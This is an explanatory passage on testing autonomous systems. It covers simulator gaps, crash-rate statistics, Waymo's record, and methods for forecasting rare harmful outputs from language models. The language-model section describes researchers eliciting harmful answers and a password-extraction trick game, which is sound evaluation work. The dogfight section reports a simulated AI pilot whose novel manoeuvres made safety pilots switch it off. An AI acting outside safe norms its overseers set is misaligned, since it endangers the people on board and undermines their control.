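| Lidar, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
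| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, the camera system did poorly in simulation but could drive the real course. Its network had learned from real images, and the rendered ones looked too different. The lidar system did better in simulation than on the real course. In the unfamiliar room, the camera network passed every simulated run but failed every real one. Someone relying only on the simulated results would have wrongly rejected the camera system for the harder course and wrongly approved it for the room.

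To find the cause of the lidar failures, the researchers gave the planning software the exact positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight real runs, so the fault was in obstacle detection, and the simulator's overly clean sensor data had hidden it. With exact positions supplied, the simulated and real paths also matched closely, despite errors in the simulated steering. The car was small, the courses were simple and the simulator's images were not fully realistic, so the size of the gap may differ for full-size vehicles, though the researchers expect similar problems there.

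A simulator can also rank competing systems wrongly. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers tested nine navigation models on a small robot in a laboratory and in a simulation made from a scan of that laboratory. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.18, and nine pairs of models ranked in the opposite order in simulation. After the researchers tuned the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. These results come from one robot in one laboratory.

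### How engineers validate a simulator

Engineers who compare a simulator with physical runs of the same scenarios should not check it against the same measurements they used to adjust it. They can compare sensor readings, the car's path, its accelerations, or whether it crashed. Of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compared sensor readings or perception, but only 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions, and only three made all four kinds of comparison.

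A simulator also has to be validated for its intended use. Engineers in *In the Driver's Seat* said that a simulator may be good enough for testing a car's path planning but unsuitable for testing its perception. Euro NCAP, which publishes European car-safety ratings, requires physical checks of simulated results but allows simulations to assume idealised perception. A good result under that procedure is therefore no evidence that the car will detect a pedestrian in poor light. Under the UN guidelines, developers should justify applying a simulator to conditions beyond those they checked physically.

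A single agreement rate between simulated and real tests can mislead. Suppose engineers run 1,000 scenarios both in simulation and with a real car, and the real car fails ten of them. A simulator that passes the car every time agrees with the real results in 99% of cases but misses all ten failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to report separately the cases where the car passes only in simulation and those where it passes only in reality, and to distinguish routine scenarios from those near the boundary between pass and fail.

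*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compares a quick, simple simulator with a slower, more detailed one across 592 scenarios. The two gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. Nearly all of the matching results were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. They disagreed mostly in dangerous scenarios, where the quick simulator missed a failure more often than it reported a false one.

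The difference was largest when another car cut in. Six automated searches with the quick simulator ran about 610 cases each and found no failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator. Six searches with the detailed simulator ran about half as many cases and found an average of 129 failures each.

Sorokin and colleagues then trained a program to predict when the simulators would agree, so that they could save the detailed one for the other cases. This method found more failures in the same time. But when they used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of cases that had passed in the quick one, 20% failed for one driving system and 16% for the other. They didn't test a real car, so the detailed simulator may have missed failures too.

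### Why ordinary agreement says little about extremes

A simulator can be accurate in everyday driving and wrong in an emergency, because some errors have no effect until a car reaches its physical limits. Take a car rounding a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second. Its tyres have to provide a sideways acceleration of

speed² ÷ radius = 13.9² ÷ 100 ≈ 1.9 m/s².

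The most they can provide before the car slides is roughly the friction of the road multiplied by gravity. With the friction values that Chandra Shekar and colleagues used, this gives

dry road: 0.9 × 9.8 ≈ 8.8 m/s²
rain: 0.6 × 9.8 ≈ 5.9 m/s².

Suppose a simulator mistakenly uses the dry-road friction value for a wet road. On a gentle bend, the simulated and real cars follow almost the same path because neither is near its grip limit, so engineers could repeat the comparison many times without noticing the mistake. If a child then runs into the road and the car needs 7 m/s² of lateral acceleration to swerve clear, the simulated car avoids the child, but the real car slides because the wet road can't provide enough grip.

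Running more simulations would not reveal this mistake, because every run would use the same wrong value. A second simulator might not reveal it either if its makers relied on the same assumption. Engineers could find it by testing a real car at its limit on a wet track. But for many extreme events, such as driving into a crowd or a head-on collision, they have no real measurements to compare with because collecting them would be too dangerous.

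Even when engineers can run extreme tests, they tend to choose milder ones out of caution. Developers had reported that a J-turn controller succeeded in about 90% of trials under its training conditions. Chandra Shekar and colleagues varied the conditions in 1,152 simulated trials, and only 16.9% met their criteria. They then used the simulator to choose settings that looked safe for a real car and made two J-turns at about 6 metres per second. The car turned through 179 and 171 degrees, close to the intended 180. These results support the simulator's prediction for that safe region, but the team has not yet run the real car outside it, where most of the simulated failures occurred.

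### A dogfight won in simulation

A simulated test with good physics can also mislead if it scores the wrong thing. In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began the Air Combat Evolution programme, which used dogfighting to develop AI that pilots could trust. In August 2020, AI agents fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA (2023). The AI won all five rounds. But its developers had not yet trained it to follow safety guidelines, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

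The programme later moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board who could switch off the AI. Many of the novel behaviours that had excited developers in simulation made the test pilots switch off the AI and end the test almost at once, according to Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reported his account, which he gave while presenting his report on military testing in March 2025.

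By contrast, the Air Force Research Laboratory says the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights over Edwards Air Force Base in California. Both accounts could be true if Wallin was describing earlier flights. The team wrote safety rules into the software and sometimes revised it within a day, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Edwards Air Force Base says the team also began with defensive manoeuvres before allowing the aircraft to fly nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour.

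Wallin's account doesn't establish whether the manoeuvres were dangerous or only unfamiliar, and a test can't show which if the pilot ends it at once. In either case, the simulation had left out the person on board who had to decide whether to let the AI continue. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Defense One (2024) that trust in the programme meant achieving the aims of the dogfight while complying with established norms for safe flying. The simulated contests had measured only whether the AI achieved those aims.

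*Safe and Effective* (Wallin, CNAS, 2025) recommends that developers work with pilots and other operators from early in a project. It warns that novel tactics may improve performance in training but put off the people who later test and use the system. It also recommends that the Department of Defense provide common, validated simulation tools so that each programme doesn't have to build its own.

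The J-turn study found a similar scoring problem. The simulator's built-in score counted any change of direction after the controller had finished. The highest score, a 54.2% success rate, went to a setting in which the controller never completed the turn and the car reached the required angle only by coasting.

### Real vehicles and simulated traffic

Mixed-reality testing reduces some of these problems by putting a real vehicle on an empty track and adding simulated road users to what it senses. The vehicle can't hit them if it fails to brake, and testers avoid much of the work of staging people and props. In the GoMentum experiment, setting up one pedestrian crossing had taken eight people half a day.

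What a test can show depends on how simulated traffic reaches the vehicle. In 2017, researchers at Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, began sending the positions of simulated vehicles to a real car by radio, ten times a second. Their tests included a simulated train at a level crossing and a simulated driver running a red light. The car's brakes and steering were real, but the radio messages bypassed its cameras and lidar, so a car whose sensors could not detect the other driver would still have received the driver's position and stopped. IEEE Spectrum reports that GPS and map errors also sometimes placed the real car off the simulated road, and the researchers had to add a correction.

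Newer systems put simulated objects into the sensor data, so the software has to detect a simulated pedestrian before it can react. Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, says its system changes the lidar and camera data within a few milliseconds on the lorry's onboard computer. The company says it has used this method for more than two years and can simulate children running out from behind parked cars or a drunk driver approaching head-on. It describes the results as highly realistic but gives no figures comparing them with physical tests.

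In the model-car experiment, mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real runs in all six settings in the table. Its images of obstacles scored 0.93 on a measure of image similarity where 1 means identical, compared with 0.21 for fully simulated ones. But the simulated objects did not always appear in the right place. When the researchers placed two obstacles side by side, the overlap between their real and simulated outlines fell from 75% at 40 centimetres to 29% at 160 centimetres, probably because of distortion near the edges of the lens.

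Mixed-reality tests, in which a real car on a track responds to simulated people and objects, still depend on how those people and objects are modeled. If a simulated cyclist is too predictable, the test will not show how the car handles unpredictable cyclists, and it will miss the same failures that an ordinary simulation would. The test is also limited to the weather and road surface at the track that day.

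Real vehicles drive in real time, so testers can repeat only a small share of their simulated cases on them. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using mixed reality to replay the critical cases identified in simulation. This would expose many false alarms, but testers would also have to replay some of the cases that the system passed comfortably in simulation to find failures that the simulation missed.

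## How many rare failures testing leaves behind

Engineers can estimate how often the failures that tracks and simulators miss will happen in total, even though nobody can list them. The estimate has to come from ordinary driving, where dangerous conditions occur at their natural frequency. A car that has driven a long way without a certain kind of crash probably has a low rate of that crash, whatever the causes would have been. Showing a lower rate takes a longer distance, and for events as rare as road deaths the distance is enormous.

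### What a clean record rules out

Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *r* per mile. The probability that a car drives *n* miles without one is

e^(−r × n).

The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The formula equals 0.05 when r × n is about 3 (more exactly 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20), so the highest rate they can't reject is

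r = 3 ÷ n.

After a million miles without a crash, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below three per million miles, but not that it is below one per million.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a driverless car does no worse, its developer would need

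3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Commoner events need far less driving: 3.9 million clean miles for the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

The 275-million-mile requirement for deaths assumes that none occur. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have three deaths on average in 275 million miles, so it would pass the test, with no deaths, only one time in 20. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time, so failing is weak evidence that a car is dangerous.

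### Showing that a car is better than people

Developers usually want to do more than cap the death rate. They want to estimate it or show that it is lower than the human rate, and both require enough deaths to count. Chance makes a count vary by roughly its square root, so a count of 96 could easily be off by 20. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need about that many deaths to measure its rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

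Comparisons are even harder when the difference is small. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths, and a car that is truly 20% safer would have about 43. A count near 43 commonly varies by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is barely distinguishable from chance, and a test of that length would show the car to be safer only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the hundred-car fleet. For a car that is 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles. The human death rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure.

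The same formulas give shorter test distances for large differences and common events. For reported injuries, 161 million miles are enough to show a 20% improvement. Testers can also reduce the miles needed by running dangerous scenarios more often than they naturally occur and correcting for this afterwards, provided they know how often each one naturally occurs.

### What the arithmetic assumes

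These calculations assume that each mile is an independent trial of the same car in the same surroundings. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes such assumptions as a useful approximation that may fail in practice, for instance when the software or the surroundings change.

A car's software would change many times in the years that such a test would take. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Applied strictly, this rule would mean that a fleet that drove 50 million miles between updates could never show a death rate below 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Most of a car's behaviour survives an update, so discarding all the earlier evidence is too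 strict, though pooling every version as if nothing had changed would give the earlier evidence too much weight. One compromise in the survey by Zhao and colleagues is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the developer states only what it can justify about the car before testing, and statisticians then use the least favourable estimate that fits both this and the test results.

The test miles also have to resemble those the car will drive later. A company that tests only in warm cities such as Phoenix won't learn how its car handles snow, however many miles it drives. If the company then expands to a place where 1% of driving is on snow, and the car has one fatal crash per million snowy miles, snow alone adds one death per 100 million miles overall, nearly as much as the entire rate for human drivers.

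Independence is the least obvious of the three assumptions. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many of Waymo's cars stopped and jammed major junctions. The cars ran similar software and met the same problem on the same evening, so their failures were not independent. Evidence about this kind of hazard depends on how many large power cuts the fleet has been through, and driving a hundred million miles between two of them adds none. The 3 ÷ *n* limit is therefore too low when *n* counts miles and failures happen in batches.

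### Two worlds with the same surprise rate

The calculations so far concern the total failure rate. Developers also try to lower this rate by driving until something goes wrong, fixing the fault and driving on. How well this works depends on how many different kinds of fault make up the total.

Koopman illustrated this in his 2018 talk with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets one surprise per million miles. A surprise is an event that the car handles unsafely and that earlier testing had not revealed. The first world has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. In each world, the developer drives a billion test miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road on Earth, and then perfectly repairs every type of surprise it has seen.

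| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in a billion miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Times each type occurs, on average | 10 | 0.01 |
| Types found and repaired | 100, almost certainly | about 995 |
| Types seen exactly once | almost certainly 0 | about 990 |
| Miles per surprise before repairs | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles per surprise after repairs | no surprises left, almost certainly | 1.01 million |

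In the first world, the chance of missing any particular type is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the repaired car is almost free of faults. In the second, the developer has repaired almost ten times as many faults but has barely lowered the surprise rate, because about 99,000 types remain. Halving the surprise rate in the second world would take about 69 billion test miles.

Real traffic presumably mixes the two. In a third world containing all the surprises of both, the car starts with two surprises per million miles. If engineers repair each type as soon as it appears, the rate falls to 0.99 per million after a billion miles, but only to 0.98 after the next billion. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* calls this slowdown a "ceiling" and warns that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*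 (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards before release may cost more than any developer can afford, even when all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

Koopman rightly put a question mark after "heavy tail" on his slide, since the worlds are a thought experiment. But ordinary software offers some evidence of a heavy tail. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Repairing thousands of them would hardly change a user's experience. Zhao and colleagues use the example to argue against testing that targets difficult scenarios regardless of how common they are. Such testing may find many faults and still improve safety less than ordinary driving that finds a few frequent ones.

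### Telling the worlds apart from the log

A developer in one of Koopman's two worlds can tell which it is by logging each surprise and checking whether the types repeat. In the first world the same hundred types recur, while in the second nearly every surprise is new. The number of surprises doesn't distinguish the worlds, because both produce about a thousand.

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns this into a number:

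share of future surprises that will be of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all surprises seen.

This works because any entry in the log, had it arrived last, would have been new to the developer only if no other entry was of the same type. The share of entries whose type appears only once therefore estimates how often the next surprise will be new. In the first world the estimate is close to 0. In the second it is 990 ÷ 1,000 = 0.99. Multiplying 0.99 by the original rate of one surprise per million miles gives the rate that will remain after perfect repairs, about one surprise per 1.01 million miles. The developer can calculate this without knowing that there are 100,000 types.

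The count must come from a log in which types can recur. If engineers repair each fault the day it appears, the log will contain a hundred types once each even in the first world, and the estimate will wrongly be 1. They can avoid this by still recording the condition after the repair, for example by logging every hand-held stop sign whether or not the car now handles it.

They also have to decide what counts as the same type, and the answer depends heavily on this. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses a version of the estimate that counts types seen fewer than a chosen number of times, and applies it to recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 types, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of the data in thinly covered types grew at each step. With even finer divisions,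 about 95% of the data fell into types with fewer than five examples.

The number of new failure types a car company finds in a log depends on how finely it classifies them. It would find none if it filed every surprise under "perception error", and would count every surprise as new if it recorded the street, the hour and the colour of the pedestrian's coat. A reasonable rule is to treat two surprises as one type when the same repair would fix both, though engineers may only learn this after attempting the repair. The basic estimate also gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death. Pal and colleagues propose weighting types by their consequences, but a developer can't know the consequences of types it has never seen.

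### Tracking surprises over time

A simpler method is to track how often surprises occur. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends counting only events that expose a gap in the requirements or in the description of the operational design domain, not ordinary programming mistakes. Interventions by test drivers can help identify these events, but someone has to work out the cause of each intervention. Surprises that occur every hour in testing will probably continue at about that rate after release. Hourly surprises are unlikely if none has occurred in a hundred thousand hours of testing.

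Software engineers have made such forecasts for more than 40 years with reliability growth models. They plot the faults found each week, fit a curve to the decline and extend it to estimate how many more they would find with further testing. Zhao and colleagues say that these models can't be trusted in advance, especially for highly reliable software, and that their predictions are occasionally badly wrong even for systems where they have generally done well. When researchers applied several of these models to Waymo's records of test-driver interventions up to 2019, different models gave different results.

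In the mixed world with immediate repairs, the surprise rate falls from 2 to about 1.37 per million miles during the first 100 million miles. An engineer who assumes that every further 100 million miles will cut the rate by the same proportion predicts 0.045 per million after a billion miles. The true figure is 0.99, 22 times as high. The forecast fails because the early decline came entirely from the common types and gave no information about the rare ones.

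Other things can lower the count without making the car safer. Staff may dismiss odd behaviour that did no harm, or the fleet may come to drive mostly on familiar streets. A rising count is ambiguous too, since the software may have got worse or the world may have changed. Surprise tracking is a sound way to predict what will happen next month on the same roads, but it is much less reliable for a new city.

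### What the driving record now settles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Some years later, when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human driver. The fleet has grown much faster than that calculation assumed. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million more than Waymo (2026) reported for the end of March.

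The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the injury comparison, it also corrects for unreported human crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
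| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row compares about three Waymo crashes with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. A 95% interval around three reaches only to about nine, so chance can't explain the gap. The injury result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles that found an 80% reduction.

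Waymo did this analysis itself, so a separate one from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, is especially useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used a different method to make the comparison fair. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the written accounts of the incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 64 of Waymo's crashes met or might have met that standard. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

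Some of their narrower results were inconclusive. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers', but that estimate was based on three crashes, and its uncertainty interval ran from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Over 271 million miles, Waymo counts nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65 for human drivers. The two studies define such crashes differently, but the added distance has made the comparison much clearer.

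This record is the strongest reply to pessimism about validation, and it holds even if the world has a heavy tail of rare hazards, because a crash rate includes crashes from causes that nobody listed. There may be a hundred thousand undiscovered hazards in San Francisco, but if together they injure fewer people than human drivers do, the cars are an improvement there. Surprises have continued. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists recalls by Waymo after cars drove into flooded streets and construction zones, and one by Zoox in July 2026 because its cars failed to identify smoke. These happened in the same period as the favourable statistics because a fleet can keep meeting new kinds of trouble while each kind remains rare.

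However, this evidence came from carrying passengers, after Waymo had already decided that its cars were ready. It suggests that Waymo's judgement before release was good, but it doesn't show that anyone could have established these crash rates beforehand, and other companies' judgement may be worse. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also put driverless cars on the road in San Francisco, and in October 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle knocked her into its path. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or anyone else, because only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously.

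### Deaths, easier roads and empty cars

Critics consider little of this final. Henry Liu, who directs the Mcity test site, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 or below, compared with 8% of human crashes. Leaving out freeways and adjusting for location remove some of this difference, but probably not all. The results don't extend to freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles for a comparison. Waymo paused freeway service in several cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data*, a news article from Arizona.

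Koopman points out that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes and agree that this lowers the injury rate. Empty cars can't account for the whole reduction, because crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about the same proportion, and Waymo says its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Waymo can partly answer the complaint that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars from recent model years. Those drivers could still be drunk or distracted, so it remains uncertain how Waymo compares with a careful person in a new car.

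Waymo and its critics agree that the evidence on deaths is insufficient. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The "serious injury or death" figure can't substitute for a death rate because it mostly counts injuries. The absence of fatal crashes in the IIHS study is also weak evidence. At the human rate in that study, cars driving 50 million miles would be in 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and would have about a one-in-three chance of being in none.

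Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, calculated a worse figure for Zipper. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, neither of which they had directly caused. That is one per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. Two crashes are too few to support this comparison. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the human figure of 1.25 deaths is well inside it. The comparison also sets fatal crashes against deaths and counts miles differently. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, the death counts against the miles of both cars in the national figure, but a fatal collision between a Waymo and a human driver counts in full against Waymo's miles alone.

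The IIHS study counts each vehicle involved in a fatal crash. By that measure, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's total is still two, that is encouraging, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. One more death would considerably weaken the evidence that Waymo is safer, even a death like the one in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and was hit by another car. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that total in about nine years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing, and its cars will be running very different software by then.

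## How wide deployment multiplies exposure to unseen conditions

As Waymo's fleet grows, it gathers evidence about rare crashes faster, but it also encounters more situations that nobody tested. The same is true of any AI system as its use spreads. More use of the same kind gives each rare fault more chances to appear, and new places and users change the conditions. Because every copy runs the same software, a condition that makes one copy fail can make hundreds fail at once. Developers can use test results to forecast the effect of more use fairly well, but those results are much less informative about a new city or about simultaneous failures across a fleet.

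### More use of the same kind

Suppose a system fails on average once in ten million uses, so the probability of failure is *p* = 0.0000001, and one use has no bearing on the next. The system gets through a single use with probability 1 − p and through *n* uses with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one failure | Failures on average |
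|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 63% | 1 |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 100 |

A developer who runs 1,000 tests will almost surely miss a fault that occurs once in ten million uses, but a billion uses will produce it about a hundred times. Both the number of tests and the number of uses are realistic for a chatbot. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of requests, and the traffic of released language models at billions a day.

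As robotaxi fleets make more trips, they meet rare conditions more often. Waymo said in a statement that it provides over half a million trips a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* At that rate, a condition that arises on one trip in a million will come up about every two weeks. When Waymo provided 50,000 trips a week, the same condition would have come up about every 20 weeks. Even if the roads haven't changed, the company would now see the problem ten times as often.

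### Forecasting the worst request

The formula gives every use the same *p*, but a language model is far more likely to give a harmful answer to some requests than to others. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used these differences to forecast failures.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. A request's elicitation probability is the chance that an answer to it will show the behaviour in question. Testers can estimate it by collecting many answers to the same request, or sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word. If *n* requests after release have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

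1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Much of the risk in wide deployment often comes from the few requests most likely to cause a failure, and the very worst of these are usually too rare to appear in a test set. Evaluators therefore need to forecast the highest probability of failure among many more requests than anyone has tested.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−3. This tenfold increase in rarity shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same proportion.

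| Share of requests | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−4 = 0.01% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−3 = 0.1% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2.25 ≈ 0.6% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1.69 ≈ 2% | forecast |

A developer who expects 100,000 requests should then expect the worst one to succeed about one time in 50, although no request in the test had a success rate near that.

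To show this pattern as a nearly straight line, Jones and colleagues give each request the score −log(−log p) and plot it against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives reason to expect the top end of the plot to be nearly straight. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

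Researchers tested the forecasts by having a language model write up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. They treated a small sample as the evaluation and a much larger one as the deployment. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the predicted worst case was within a factor of ten of the true one in 86% of the misuse forecasts. Across all the sizes they tried, including evaluations of only 100 requests, the figure was 72%. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

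The forecast is still informative even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, because elicitation probabilities range over many powers of ten. One weakness is that most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of harmful answers in general. A smaller test that sampled whole answers also gave accurate forecasts.

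The method assumes that requests in the evaluation and requests after release come from the same distribution, so it can forecast the effects of more requests of the same kind but not of new kinds. Jones and colleagues hope that past requests will represent future ones for many risks, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users take it into new settings as its abilities grow.

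### When the test sample lacks a kind of request

Later work shows that the forecast can fail even when the users stay the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine that one request in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply when it should refuse. A million test requests would have only about a 1% chance of including one, while ten billion requests after release would include about a hundred. If these requests differ in kind from ordinary ones, the scores of ordinary requests may contain no trace of them, and no forecast based on those scores can predict them.

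They then tested the forecast on real user prompts labeled as toxic in a dataset, using the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050. They also deliberately changed the distribution in a game where people try to trick a model into revealing a password. When the evaluation contained only the mildest family of tricks, the forecast's average squared error more than quadrupled.

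Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst cases fall close to the forecast line, instead of changing the forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, and it worked about as well after the change of distribution. But the training needed samples of the tricks missing from the evaluation, and developers can't supply samples of tricks nobody has thought of.

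An easier test can produce more favourable results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful questions and split the 7,725 versions at random, 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The forecasts were reliable, but almost every question in the deployment set also had paraphrases in the evaluation set, so the model faced new wordings and hardly any new subjects.

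Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce endless or repetitive answers to randomly generated prompts. Because changing how they generated the prompts substantially changed the estimates for the same model, they warn against reading the results as rates for real use. The *p* in the exposure formula depends on both the system and its use, so it can change when the use does, even if the developer does not change the system.

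### New places and different weather

A self-driving car can fail more often in a new city if floods or snow are more common there. Suppose a car fails in one of every ten encounters with a flooded road. In a dry city, it meets a flooded road once every 10 million miles, so floods cause one failure per 100 million miles. In a rainy city, it meets one every 100,000 miles, so the same software fails once per million miles because of floods, a hundred times as often. The company may not know the one-in-ten failure rate before it expands to the rainy city, because its cars have met so few floods.

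A new place can also raise the chance of failure in conditions that look ordinary. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a driving model trained on recordings from Boston and evaluated on three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in the three districts. Letting the model adapt during evaluation helped, but the best district still had six times Boston's rate. *CityGen* (2026) also reports significantly worse performance in unseen cities. A company would normally prepare more carefully for each city, so these figures show what happens without that preparation.

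Waymo ran into this problem in 2026 while it was expanding rapidly. It opened in Dallas in February, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. That day, as an interim repair, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect.

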